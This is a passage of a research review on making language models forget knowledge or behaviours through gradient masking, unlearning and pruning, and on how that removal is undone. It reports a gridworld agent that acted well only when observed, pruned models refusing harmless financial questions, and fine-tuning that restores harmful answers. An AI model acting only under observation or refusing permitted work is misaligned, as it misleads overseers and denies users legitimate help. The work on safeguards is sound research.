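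Cloud and colleagues also found that the method works when labels are incomplete. In a model with 303 million weights, they let the word "California" train only one entry of the activations in the middle layers. Afterward, the words most aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted training on those words. They call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part of the network has learned something useful for related text, it reduces the prediction error on that text, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing.

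Because the setup of their largest test was crude, removing hazardous knowledge also damaged the model's general performance. They used 20 words related to virology to train a reserved region in a model with 0.7 billion weights, then deleted the region. The loss rose by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The increase was larger for biology only after they had repaired the model with brief training on web text and then retrained it on two biology texts. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level for biology and 0.03 above it for web text.

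### A benchmark with a known answer

*LACUNA* uses gradient masking to test unlearning methods. The researchers continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of general text and personal data about 1,200 fictional people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the maskable weights, with no overlap between groups. The maskable weights were all those outside the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers of the network. Text about a person could update only the weights assigned to that person's group, while general text updated the whole model.

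The researchers then used 150 of the profiles to train the last two layers to answer questions, and kept only people whose details the model could recall. For each of four kinds of detail (email address, birth city, phone number and driver's license), the final test has 100 people to forget and 100 to retain. Those to forget come from three of the groups and those to retain from the other three, so the two sets of facts went into different weights.

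To measure localization precision, the researchers score each weight by how much an unlearning method changed it. The precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups has a higher score than a randomly chosen one from anywhere else. Suppose two forget weights changed by 0.9 and 0.3, and three other weights by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The forget weight has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the precision is 0.83. A method that ignores location would get 0.5. The researchers also tried scores that take the direction of the change into account, or compare it with the change in a model that had learned the facts without masks. For each method, they report the score that gives the best result.

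They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, rewrites MLP output matrices, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to train, and SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less probable. For comparison, they built an "oracle" that is given the true location and changes only the weights of the forget groups, raising the loss on the facts to forget and lowering it on the facts to retain. The table shows the results for email addresses. "Still recalled" is the share of tokens in the forgotten answers that the model still predicts correctly, and the last two columns show the change in score on MMLU's exam questions.

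| Method | Precision, 1B | Still recalled, 1B | Still recalled, 7B | MMLU, 1B | MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Precision was almost the same for the other details and for the larger model. AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored at most 0.501, SimNPO between 0.512 and 0.516, and the oracle at least 0.910.

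SimNPO's slight advantage over chance seems to arise because it changes the weights that had stored any personal data slightly more than other weights, whether or not it should forget that data. When the researchers counted the weights of all six groups as correct, its precision for email addresses in the smaller model was 0.519. If SimNPO treated forget and retain weights exactly alike, its precision for the forget groups alone would be 0.516, which is about what they measured.

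### Does the right location make removal last?

The researchers also tried to make the forgotten details resurface. They fine-tuned each model on questions about other fictional people, whose details it had memorized but not been trained to forget. Then they asked about each forgotten person 200 times and counted the people for whom the model gave the right detail at least once. Many people's email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the oracle. The researchers take this as evidence that precise unlearning erases knowledge while imprecise unlearning only hides it.

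The results for other details fit this conclusion less well. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, despite a precision close to chance. MemFlex, with a precision of 0.500, leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. High precision is therefore not necessary for passing this test. The oracle does show that a simple method can pass it without much damage to other abilities, whereas SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points.

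It is also unclear how much of the oracle's success comes from targeting the right weights, because it differs from the other three methods in both its training objective and the weights it changes. A cleaner test would apply the same objective to an equally large set of wrong weights, as Lee and colleagues did, and then try to make the facts resurface.

The correct weights are scattered at random through every maskable matrix, which helps explain the low precision of existing methods. A method that edits a whole matrix or trains a whole module can't pick out 15% of its entries. Precision was no better when the researchers measured AlphaEdit and MemFlex only within the components these methods can change, as one would expect with a scattered mask. The researchers also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, which stored the profiles about equally well. A benchmark built with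 those masks would be fairer to methods that look for neurons.

### Would ordinary knowledge sit in so few weights?

The researchers chose the 5% at random, and all six groups of weights learned their profiles. The training procedure, rather than anything about the facts, therefore determined where they were stored. This agrees with the finding that many random sets of weights can learn the same task. In unrestricted training, all the weights can learn a fact, so it need not end up in any particular 5%.

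Five percent is also a large share for a pruning study. In the 7-billion-weight model, it is roughly 300 million weights to store the profiles of a couple of hundred people. With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorized enough of the profiles to be useful. A small set of weights may be hard to train at ordinary learning rates, as Adewuyi and colleagues found when they trained small random sets. Lack of storage space can't be the reason, because even 1% of the larger model is tens of millions of weights. The 5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many weights a fact occupies.

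A poor score on this benchmark also doesn't prove that a method would fail on ordinary knowledge. If normal training concentrates some facts in a few early MLPs, as Guo and colleagues' work on athletes suggests, a method designed to find such places would have nothing to find in a random mask. *LACUNA* acknowledges that dense models may not store memories in a very localized form. It suggests that, for sensitive data, confining memorization to particular weights during training may be better than looking for it later.

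### Training a subject into removable weights

Shilov and colleagues do this for whole subjects. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves some weights for a subject that developers may want to remove, such as biology, and treats three kinds of training text differently:

| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
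| Labeled as not biology | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The second row prevents the problem in the four-weight example, where the other weights could come to depend on the reserved ones. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with about 3.7% of the text labeled as biology. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer, about 4.2 million weights in total, or 1.7% of the model. They labeled only a tenth of the other articles as "not biology" and left the rest unlabeled.

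The usual alternative is data filtering, which leaves the unwanted text out of the training data. One filtered model was trained without biology articles, and another also without articles on medicine, chemistry or the environment. Shilov and colleagues calculated how much ordinary training would have produced the same loss as each model, and expressed the shortfall from a full training run as a penalty. A penalty of 95% means that 5% of the full run would have been enough. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

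| Test articles | SGTM | Biology filtered out | Related subjects also filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Other subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models spent the saved training steps on other text.

Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off than filtering, because it had a higher loss on biology at any given loss on other subjects. With a fixed training budget, as the table shows, SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than the simpler filter, but it also removed about five times as much knowledge of related subjects and slowed learning on general ones by 5% (6% elsewhere in the paper). In this experiment, simple filtering looks like the better choice for a developer who has accurate labels and only needs a model without biology knowledge.

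### When the labels are wrong

But accurate labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer who filters with it discards over 8% of the training data, most of it harmless. A less sensitive setting would keep more harmless text but let more hazardous documents through.

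Shilov and colleagues studied missed documents under controlled conditions by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the subject to remove, and deliberately leaving some of the Spanish stories unlabeled. In one run, the training data for the largest model (64 million weights) included 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio of these two numbers, 0.7%, leakage. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, leakage in this model stayed between 0.5% and 2%. A model trained on filtered data learns from everything the filter misses, so its leakage is 100% by definition.

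The explanation seems to be absorption. When Shilov and colleagues fed a trained model Spanish text without masking, the text mostly changed the reserved weights, while English text mostly changed the others. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though current models are far larger.

This is a favorable test because the researchers chose the unlabeled stories at random, so those stories closely resembled the labeled ones. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, such as a chemistry forum thread that contains a dangerous procedure. The reserved weights may not have learned enough from typical documents to absorb unusual ones. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat more realistic because articles on medicine contain biology that nobody labeled. SGTM still produced a higher biology loss there than either filter did.

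### How quickly the subject comes back

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other articles. They counted how many steps each model needed to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model that had never had biology removed.

| How biology was removed | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
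| Biology filtered out | 325 | 85 million |
| Related subjects also filtered out | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The full training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, and the SGTM model needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a trained model's activations on the unwanted subject, recovered seven times faster than the SGTM model.

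A model that is worse at everything would also relearn slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about the same loss on general subjects as the SGTM model. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the model with only biology filtered out, but its biology loss fell faster in the early steps. They suggest that the deletion removed some of the knowledge only superficially, which made it easier to recover.

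With reserved weights, a single training run could produce both a complete model for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else, but the standard settings don't achieve this. Even before the deletion, the complete model had learned biology so inefficiently that its penalty was 85%. Letting biology text update more of the shared weights lowered this to 30%, but it also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%. Strict confinement makes knowledge easier to remove partly because the model learns it less efficiently in the first place.

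Gradient masking can help even if developers never delete the reserved weights. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, found that ordinary unlearning did less damage to other subjects in models trained with gradient masking.

### Larger models and several subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. The method, GRAM, adds a small MLP, or module, to each layer for every restricted subject. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private code. During training, text on virology, for example, always updates the virology modules but updates the shared weights only half the time. Switching off a subject's modules removes the model's knowledge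 of that subject.

The share of updates that reach the shared weights controls the trade-off that Shilov and colleagues found. Roland and colleagues raised this share from none of the updates to all of them in a small model trained on stories. They express each result as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss, so a ratio of 1 means the model lost no ability. The ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 for topics the model should keep, but it also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 for removed topics.

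With 800 million weights and complete labels, GRAM kept and removed the four subjects about as well as separate models trained on filtered data. Filtering needed five training runs to produce one model without the restricted subjects and four models with one subject each, while GRAM needed one run. Its four modules can be active in any combination, so that run gives 16 versions of the model. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of a removed subject mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method applied after training, but GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did. This is a small attack, and Roland and colleagues expect more data would bring back part of the ability even in filtered models.

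An alternative without gradient masking did about as well in this test. It trains the shared model without the restricted subjects, freezes it, and then trains a separate low-rank adapter for each subject. Masking did better when several subjects were active at once, and its advantage was larger when half of the labels were missing. With those labels missing, the compute ratio for removed subjects in a model with 400 million weights was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. GRAM's ratio for general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

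GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both methods removed knowledge more completely in larger models. The evidence is weaker for the two largest sizes, which had only one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's performance on virology, the subject it was meant to keep, jumped above the trend, which Roland and colleagues attribute to how its training settings interact with model size. They measured only how well the models predict text, and didn't test whether the separation remains after instruction tuning or safety training, which public chatbots go through.

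The modules are not sparse in the sense used in the pruning studies. Each subject has about 49 million weights in the 800-million-weight model and 351 million in the largest one. Developers can still remove a subject cleanly because they know where its weights are.

### Removing one article out of six million

Having a separate module for each subject is impractical when there are millions of items to remove separately. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, also object that masking gradients prevents the model from learning jointly from different sources. They instead control which neurons are active. Each layer of their 1-billion-weight model has 500 shared neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each Wikipedia article switches on its own set of 100 sinks, which a random number generator picks using the article's title.

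The shared neurons receive updates from all the articles, which partly cancel out. Each article shares its sinks with far fewer other articles, so the sinks learn its particular details first, and the shared neurons keep mainly what many articles have in common. An earlier version of the idea, *Memorization Sinks* (2025), relied on the same text switching on the same neurons each time. It tolerated mistakes in this switching in up to 10% of cases but worked less well at 50%.

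Ghosal and colleagues trained the model on about 6 million articles. To remove an article, they used the sinks of the most similar other article instead of its own. The model then lost most facts that appeared only in the removed article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. In a second experiment, they removed the Harry Potter books, and the removal withstood a relearning attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

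The model stores knowledge of each article in a combination of sink neurons. Two articles share only about one sink per layer on average, but about 75,000 articles use each sink. Leaving a combination unused does not erase it, and anyone who has the weights and the article's title could switch it on again. To prevent this, a developer who publishes the weights would have to set those sinks to zero, which would also disable about 1% of every other article's sinks on average.

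### From subjects to behavior

All of these methods need some labels showing which text belongs to the target. A subject such as virology has its own documents, but a tendency such as complying with harmful requests may draw on almost anything the model has read. Cloud and colleagues tried gradient routing on a behavior in a much simpler setting, a five-by-five grid where an agent can end at a diamond or a ghost. The researchers wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but they let the training process observe which one the agent reached in only some episodes. The agent could tell which squares were under observation. Ordinary reward training taught it to avoid the ghost when observed and to go to a nearby ghost when not.

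With gradient routing, the agent had one module for each destination. Episodes whose endpoint was observed trained only the matching module, and unlabeled episodes trained the whole network. Cloud and colleagues then ran the agent with only the diamond module on. With 5% of squares observed, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation. Removing the ghost module works here because the agent can still go to the diamond without it. Cloud and colleagues caution that, in general, a network may not behave coherently after such a removal.

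## Removing a localized behavior: damage nearby and recovery

Developers rarely train models with weights reserved for a behavior they may later want to remove, so they usually have to remove it from a finished model. Tests run right after the removal can make it look more successful than it was, because they may not cover the abilities it damaged and don't show whether the behavior will return with further training.

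### Refusing harmless questions

When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind harmful compliance, most benchmark scores fell only slightly. To check for damage to behavior closer to what they had removed, they generated a set of harmless requests for financial advice. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, so the weights behind harmful answers may also help produce legitimate ones.

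| Model | Refusals, before pruning | After | Apologies, before | After | Long answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0% | 0% | 86.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 1.4% | 0% | 73.0% | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 45.9% | 98.8% | 89.7% |

Llama stopped answering most of the questions. The Qwen models often apologized but then usually answered anyway.

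Standard benchmarks miss this because they mostly test subjects that safety training doesn't cover, such as trivia and school math. Many are also multiple choice, and these are usually scored by checking which option the model gives the highest probability, so the model can't refuse.

The pruning method may have contributed to the damage. It protects weights that matter for harmless Alpaca instructions, but the version of Alpaca it uses leaves out safety-related prompts. It may therefore fail to protect weights needed for harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones. Adding such questions to the Alpaca instructions and pruning again would test this.

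Orgad and colleagues chose finance because they expected problems there, so 70% is not an estimate of how often the pruned Llama refuses harmless requests in general.

### Damage when subjects share structure

Removing a behavior should do more damage to abilities that share more of the network with it, an overlap researchers call "entanglement". Wybitul and colleagues tested this idea by varying the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same.

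One experiment used six models, each with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. The models used selective gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps, and ordinary training before that. The weights reserved for biology were not deleted. Masking was used only to make the models process biology differently from other subjects, which was checked by comparing the final layer's activations. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking.

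They then applied three unlearning methods to each model, without giving the methods any information about where the biology knowledge was. They compared the damage to unrelated subjects at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

- One method raises the loss on biology while lowering it on other text. It did about four times less damage in the models with at least 60% masking than in the model with none.
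- RMU, which scrambles the activations for biology, also did about four times less damage in the most disentangled models.
- The third method pushes the weights far from their original values while training on other text. It did only about 1.3 times less damage, and the error ranges overlapped.

Medicine, chemistry and environmental science are closer to biology, and the unlearning methods were not set up to protect them. The first method again did about a quarter as much damage in the models with more masking, but RMU showed no clear pattern.

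This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement makes removal more damaging, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement without changing anything else. Masking also concentrates biology knowledge in the reserved weights, which could make that knowledge easier to unlearn.

### How harmful answers come back

Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned their pruned models on 30 harmful examples. They write in the main text that this largely restored harmful answers, but in an appendix they call the recovery partial. The extent is hard to measure because the StrongREJECT classifier sometimes gives useless answers high scores. When asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the unpruned model gave a full specification and scored 0.95. The pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description, but still scored 0.81. When asked for a poem praising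 genocide, the pruned model wrote a condemnation, which scored higher than the unpruned model's praise (0.47 against 0.36).

They therefore had another language model rate each answer from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be to a malicious user. The median rating for the unpruned models was 9. The pruned models had many more answers rated between 1 and 4. These often had the format of a harmful answer but lacked the necessary details.

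Thirty examples are too few to teach a model the facts behind malware, privacy violations and the other harms in the test, so much of that knowledge must have survived the pruning, though the models had not fully regained the ability to use it.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the effect. Orgad and colleagues trained the models on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and then made harmful requests directly.

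| Model | Unpruned, before fine-tuning | Unpruned, after | Pruned, before | Pruned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.204 | 0.011 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.153 |

Pruning still helped in all three models. But after harmless fine-tuning, the pruned 32-billion-weight model was more harmful than the unpruned model had been before fine-tuning. A developer who prunes a model and then adapts it for customer service could lose much of the benefit without noticing.

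### Recovering knowledge or learning it again

A behavior that returns after retraining may have survived the removal, or the model may have relearned it from scratch. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied small models trained to find names of people, places and organizations in text. The researchers pruned the half of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, this reduced the F1 score (a combined measure of missed names and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score returned to 0.915.

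After retraining, the concept of a place name appeared in earlier layers than before, often in neurons that had already responded to something similar. Deleting the neurons that represent a concept therefore doesn't stop other neurons from coming to represent it. But Lo and colleagues retrained the models on the task's own data, so the remaining neurons could have learned much of it afresh. In DistilGPT2, another of their models, pruning random neurons as a control did more damage than pruning the selected ones, which raises doubts about the selection.

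To tell recovery from new learning, researchers need to compare against a model that never learned the target. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They tried to make a classifier forget 500 pictures of airplanes, and chose unusual ones because a classifier can recognize typical ones even if it has never seen them.

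After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was around 50%, similar to that of a classifier trained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned both classifiers on only the other pictures. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the classifier trained without them stayed at about 50%. The extra accuracy can't have come from the fine-tuning data, so the unlearned classifier must have retained information about the forgotten pictures.

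### Distance and durability

Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearning lasted longer when it moved the weights further from their original values:

distance = ‖unlearned weights − original weights‖₂

They therefore designed methods to increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the damage by training on the data to be kept. These methods resisted relearning much better than most earlier ones, but the most durable had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar link in language models, where the method that changed the weights most was the hardest to reverse.

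Sparse pruning moves a model only a short distance in parameter space. Setting 40,000 weights of typical size 0.02 to zero moves the model by 0.02 × √40,000 = 4. Adding noise of typical size 0.002 to all 8 billion weights moves it by about 179, even though each weight changes by a tenth as much.

However, distance alone can be misleading, as Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) show with a version of this example in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They added noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B, which moved the model almost as far as their pruning method did. The noise lowered its accuracy on questions about cyberattacks only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Accuracy did not recover after retraining, but there was almost nothing to recover, so this is not evidence of durable removal.

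They propose a score that also takes into account which weights changed. For a weight *w*, let *f* be the average strength of its input on the facts to forget, and *r* the strength on the text to retain. The weight's importance is |*w*| · *f*/*r* for forgetting and |*w*| · *r*/*f* for retaining. The score is

cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where F and R list these two kinds of importance for all weights, D lists the squared changes, and cos measures how closely two lists match in direction.

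Suppose two weights are both 0.5. The first has *f* = 4 and *r* = 1, and the second has *f* = 1 and *r* = 4, so F = (2, 0.125) and R = (0.125, 2). Zeroing only the first weight scores 0.94. Changing both equally scores 0, however large the change.

This could predict durability because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input. If the input is close to zero on ordinary text, fine-tuning on such text hardly changes the weight, so the removal lasts. This protection weakens if the fine-tuning data include the forgotten facts, which activate the input again.

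Chen and colleagues tested the score on 30 unlearned models, retraining them on both the forgotten and the retained facts. Its rank correlation with the amount of recovery was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. When they left out models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The score succeeds mainly because it separates selective changes from changes spread over all the weights, and it is much less precise among models with spread-out changes.

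### The cost of a more durable cut

The pruning method removes weights that matter more for what the model should forget than for what it should keep. The table shows the effect of removing different numbers of weights from a 1-billion-weight Llama model that had learned facts about invented authors. Extraction strength is 1 if the model can produce the whole answer from the question alone, and 0 if it can't complete any part of the answer by itself. The retraining used only facts the model was supposed to keep.

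| Share of MLP weights pruned | Extraction strength after pruning | After retraining | General usefulness after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.163 | 0.219 | 0.544 |
| 1% | 0.107 | 0.147 | 0.520 |
| 3% | 0.062 | 0.100 | 0.408 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.076 | 0.316 |
| 10% | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.143 |
| Model that never learned the facts | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.593 |

Smaller cuts preserved more of the model's usefulness but left more of the facts recoverable. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) similarly found that updating all the weights did too much damage, while updating a tenth of them preserved usefulness even after ten removal requests.

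The largest cuts may seem durable partly because they damaged the model, since a model that has lost three quarters of its usefulness is also worse at stating facts. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) draws the same distinction between resistance and collapse. It compares how much unlearning changed the model's internal structure for the target and for general text. Models often recovered the removed knowledge when unlearning had mainly changed the structure for the target. After RMU, for example, modest retraining raised accuracy on hazardous questions by 27 percentage points.

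Retraining can eventually undo even careful pruning. Chen and colleagues pruned 3% of a model's MLP weights, then retrained it on data that included the forgotten facts. After one pass through the data, its extraction strength was 0.120, compared with 0.461 for a model treated with RMU. After ten passes, the pruned model reached 0.752 and the RMU model 0.999, while a model learning the facts for the first time reached 0.365.

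A small change can last. The oracle in *LACUNA* changed only the weights that held the facts and resisted relearning fairly well, but it had been given their location. Orgad and colleagues removed a far smaller share than Chen and colleagues did, and they tested recovery at only one size of cut per model, so it is unclear whether a larger cut would have lasted longer.

### How to check a localization claim

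Before testing a claim that a behavior depends on a certain set of weights, researchers should decide how far the behavior has to fall and how much other damage is acceptable. They can then go through seven checks:

1. Delete random weights, matching the number, size and matrix of the chosen ones. If this reduces the behavior as much, the choice of weights doesn't matter and the claim fails.
2. Keep the chosen weights and delete the next ones in the ranking. If that works about as well, the behavior is not confined to the chosen set, and its reported size mostly reflects where the researchers stopped.
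3. Repeat the search with another random seed and a different dataset. If the new list has little in common with the old one, the researchers have not found *the* location, even if deleting either list works.
4. Test forms of the behavior that played no part in the search, such as new requests, other languages and different question formats. If the behavior survives in these forms, the weights may serve only one route to it.
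5. Measure the harmless tasks closest to the behavior, as Orgad and colleagues did with financial advice. A large loss there means that the weights are not specific to the behavior, whatever the average benchmark score.
6. Suppress refusal and test again. If the behavior returns, the deletion mainly made the model refuse more. If the output is gibberish, check that the model still writes coherently about related harmless subjects, because otherwise the deletion may have damaged writing in general.
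7. Retrain the model briefly and compare it with one that never had the behavior. If the behavior returns much faster in the pruned model, the deletion disabled it without removing what it depends on.

The relearning check needs the most care. Models that have forgotten different amounts are hard to compare, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) matches them by how much they have forgotten before retraining. The check also needs more than one dataset, because results can differ between them. *UNO* (2025) tested image generators that had unlearned one class of pictures, and they all regained less of that class than a generator trained without it on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. For behavior learned in pretraining, a model that never had it is usually unavailable, and the closest substitute is a similar model trained on filtered data.

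Failing this last check means that deleting the weights didn't erase the underlying knowledge, though the weights may still have been necessary before retraining.

### Hosted models and released weights

Whether fast recovery matters depends on who can change the weights. If a company runs the model on its own servers and users can only send it text, the users can't retrain it, so sparse removal is a reasonable extra safeguard. It adds no computation when the model runs, it can still work when a prompt gets past refusal, and the company can restore the old weights if the model starts turning away legitimate customers. It doesn't replace other safeguards, since some jailbreaks still drew harmful answers from the pruned models. A company that lets customers fine-tune the model should repeat the tests on the fine-tuned versions, because even harmless training data can undo part of the removal.

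Sparse removal is a weak safeguard for a model whose weights anyone can download. Users can fine-tune the model or, if the original version is also public, use that instead. Orgad and colleagues describe their results as "insight rather than a deployable defense". Keeping dangerous material out of the training data, or confining it to weights that the developer deletes before release, gives users less to recover, but developers have to plan for either before training.
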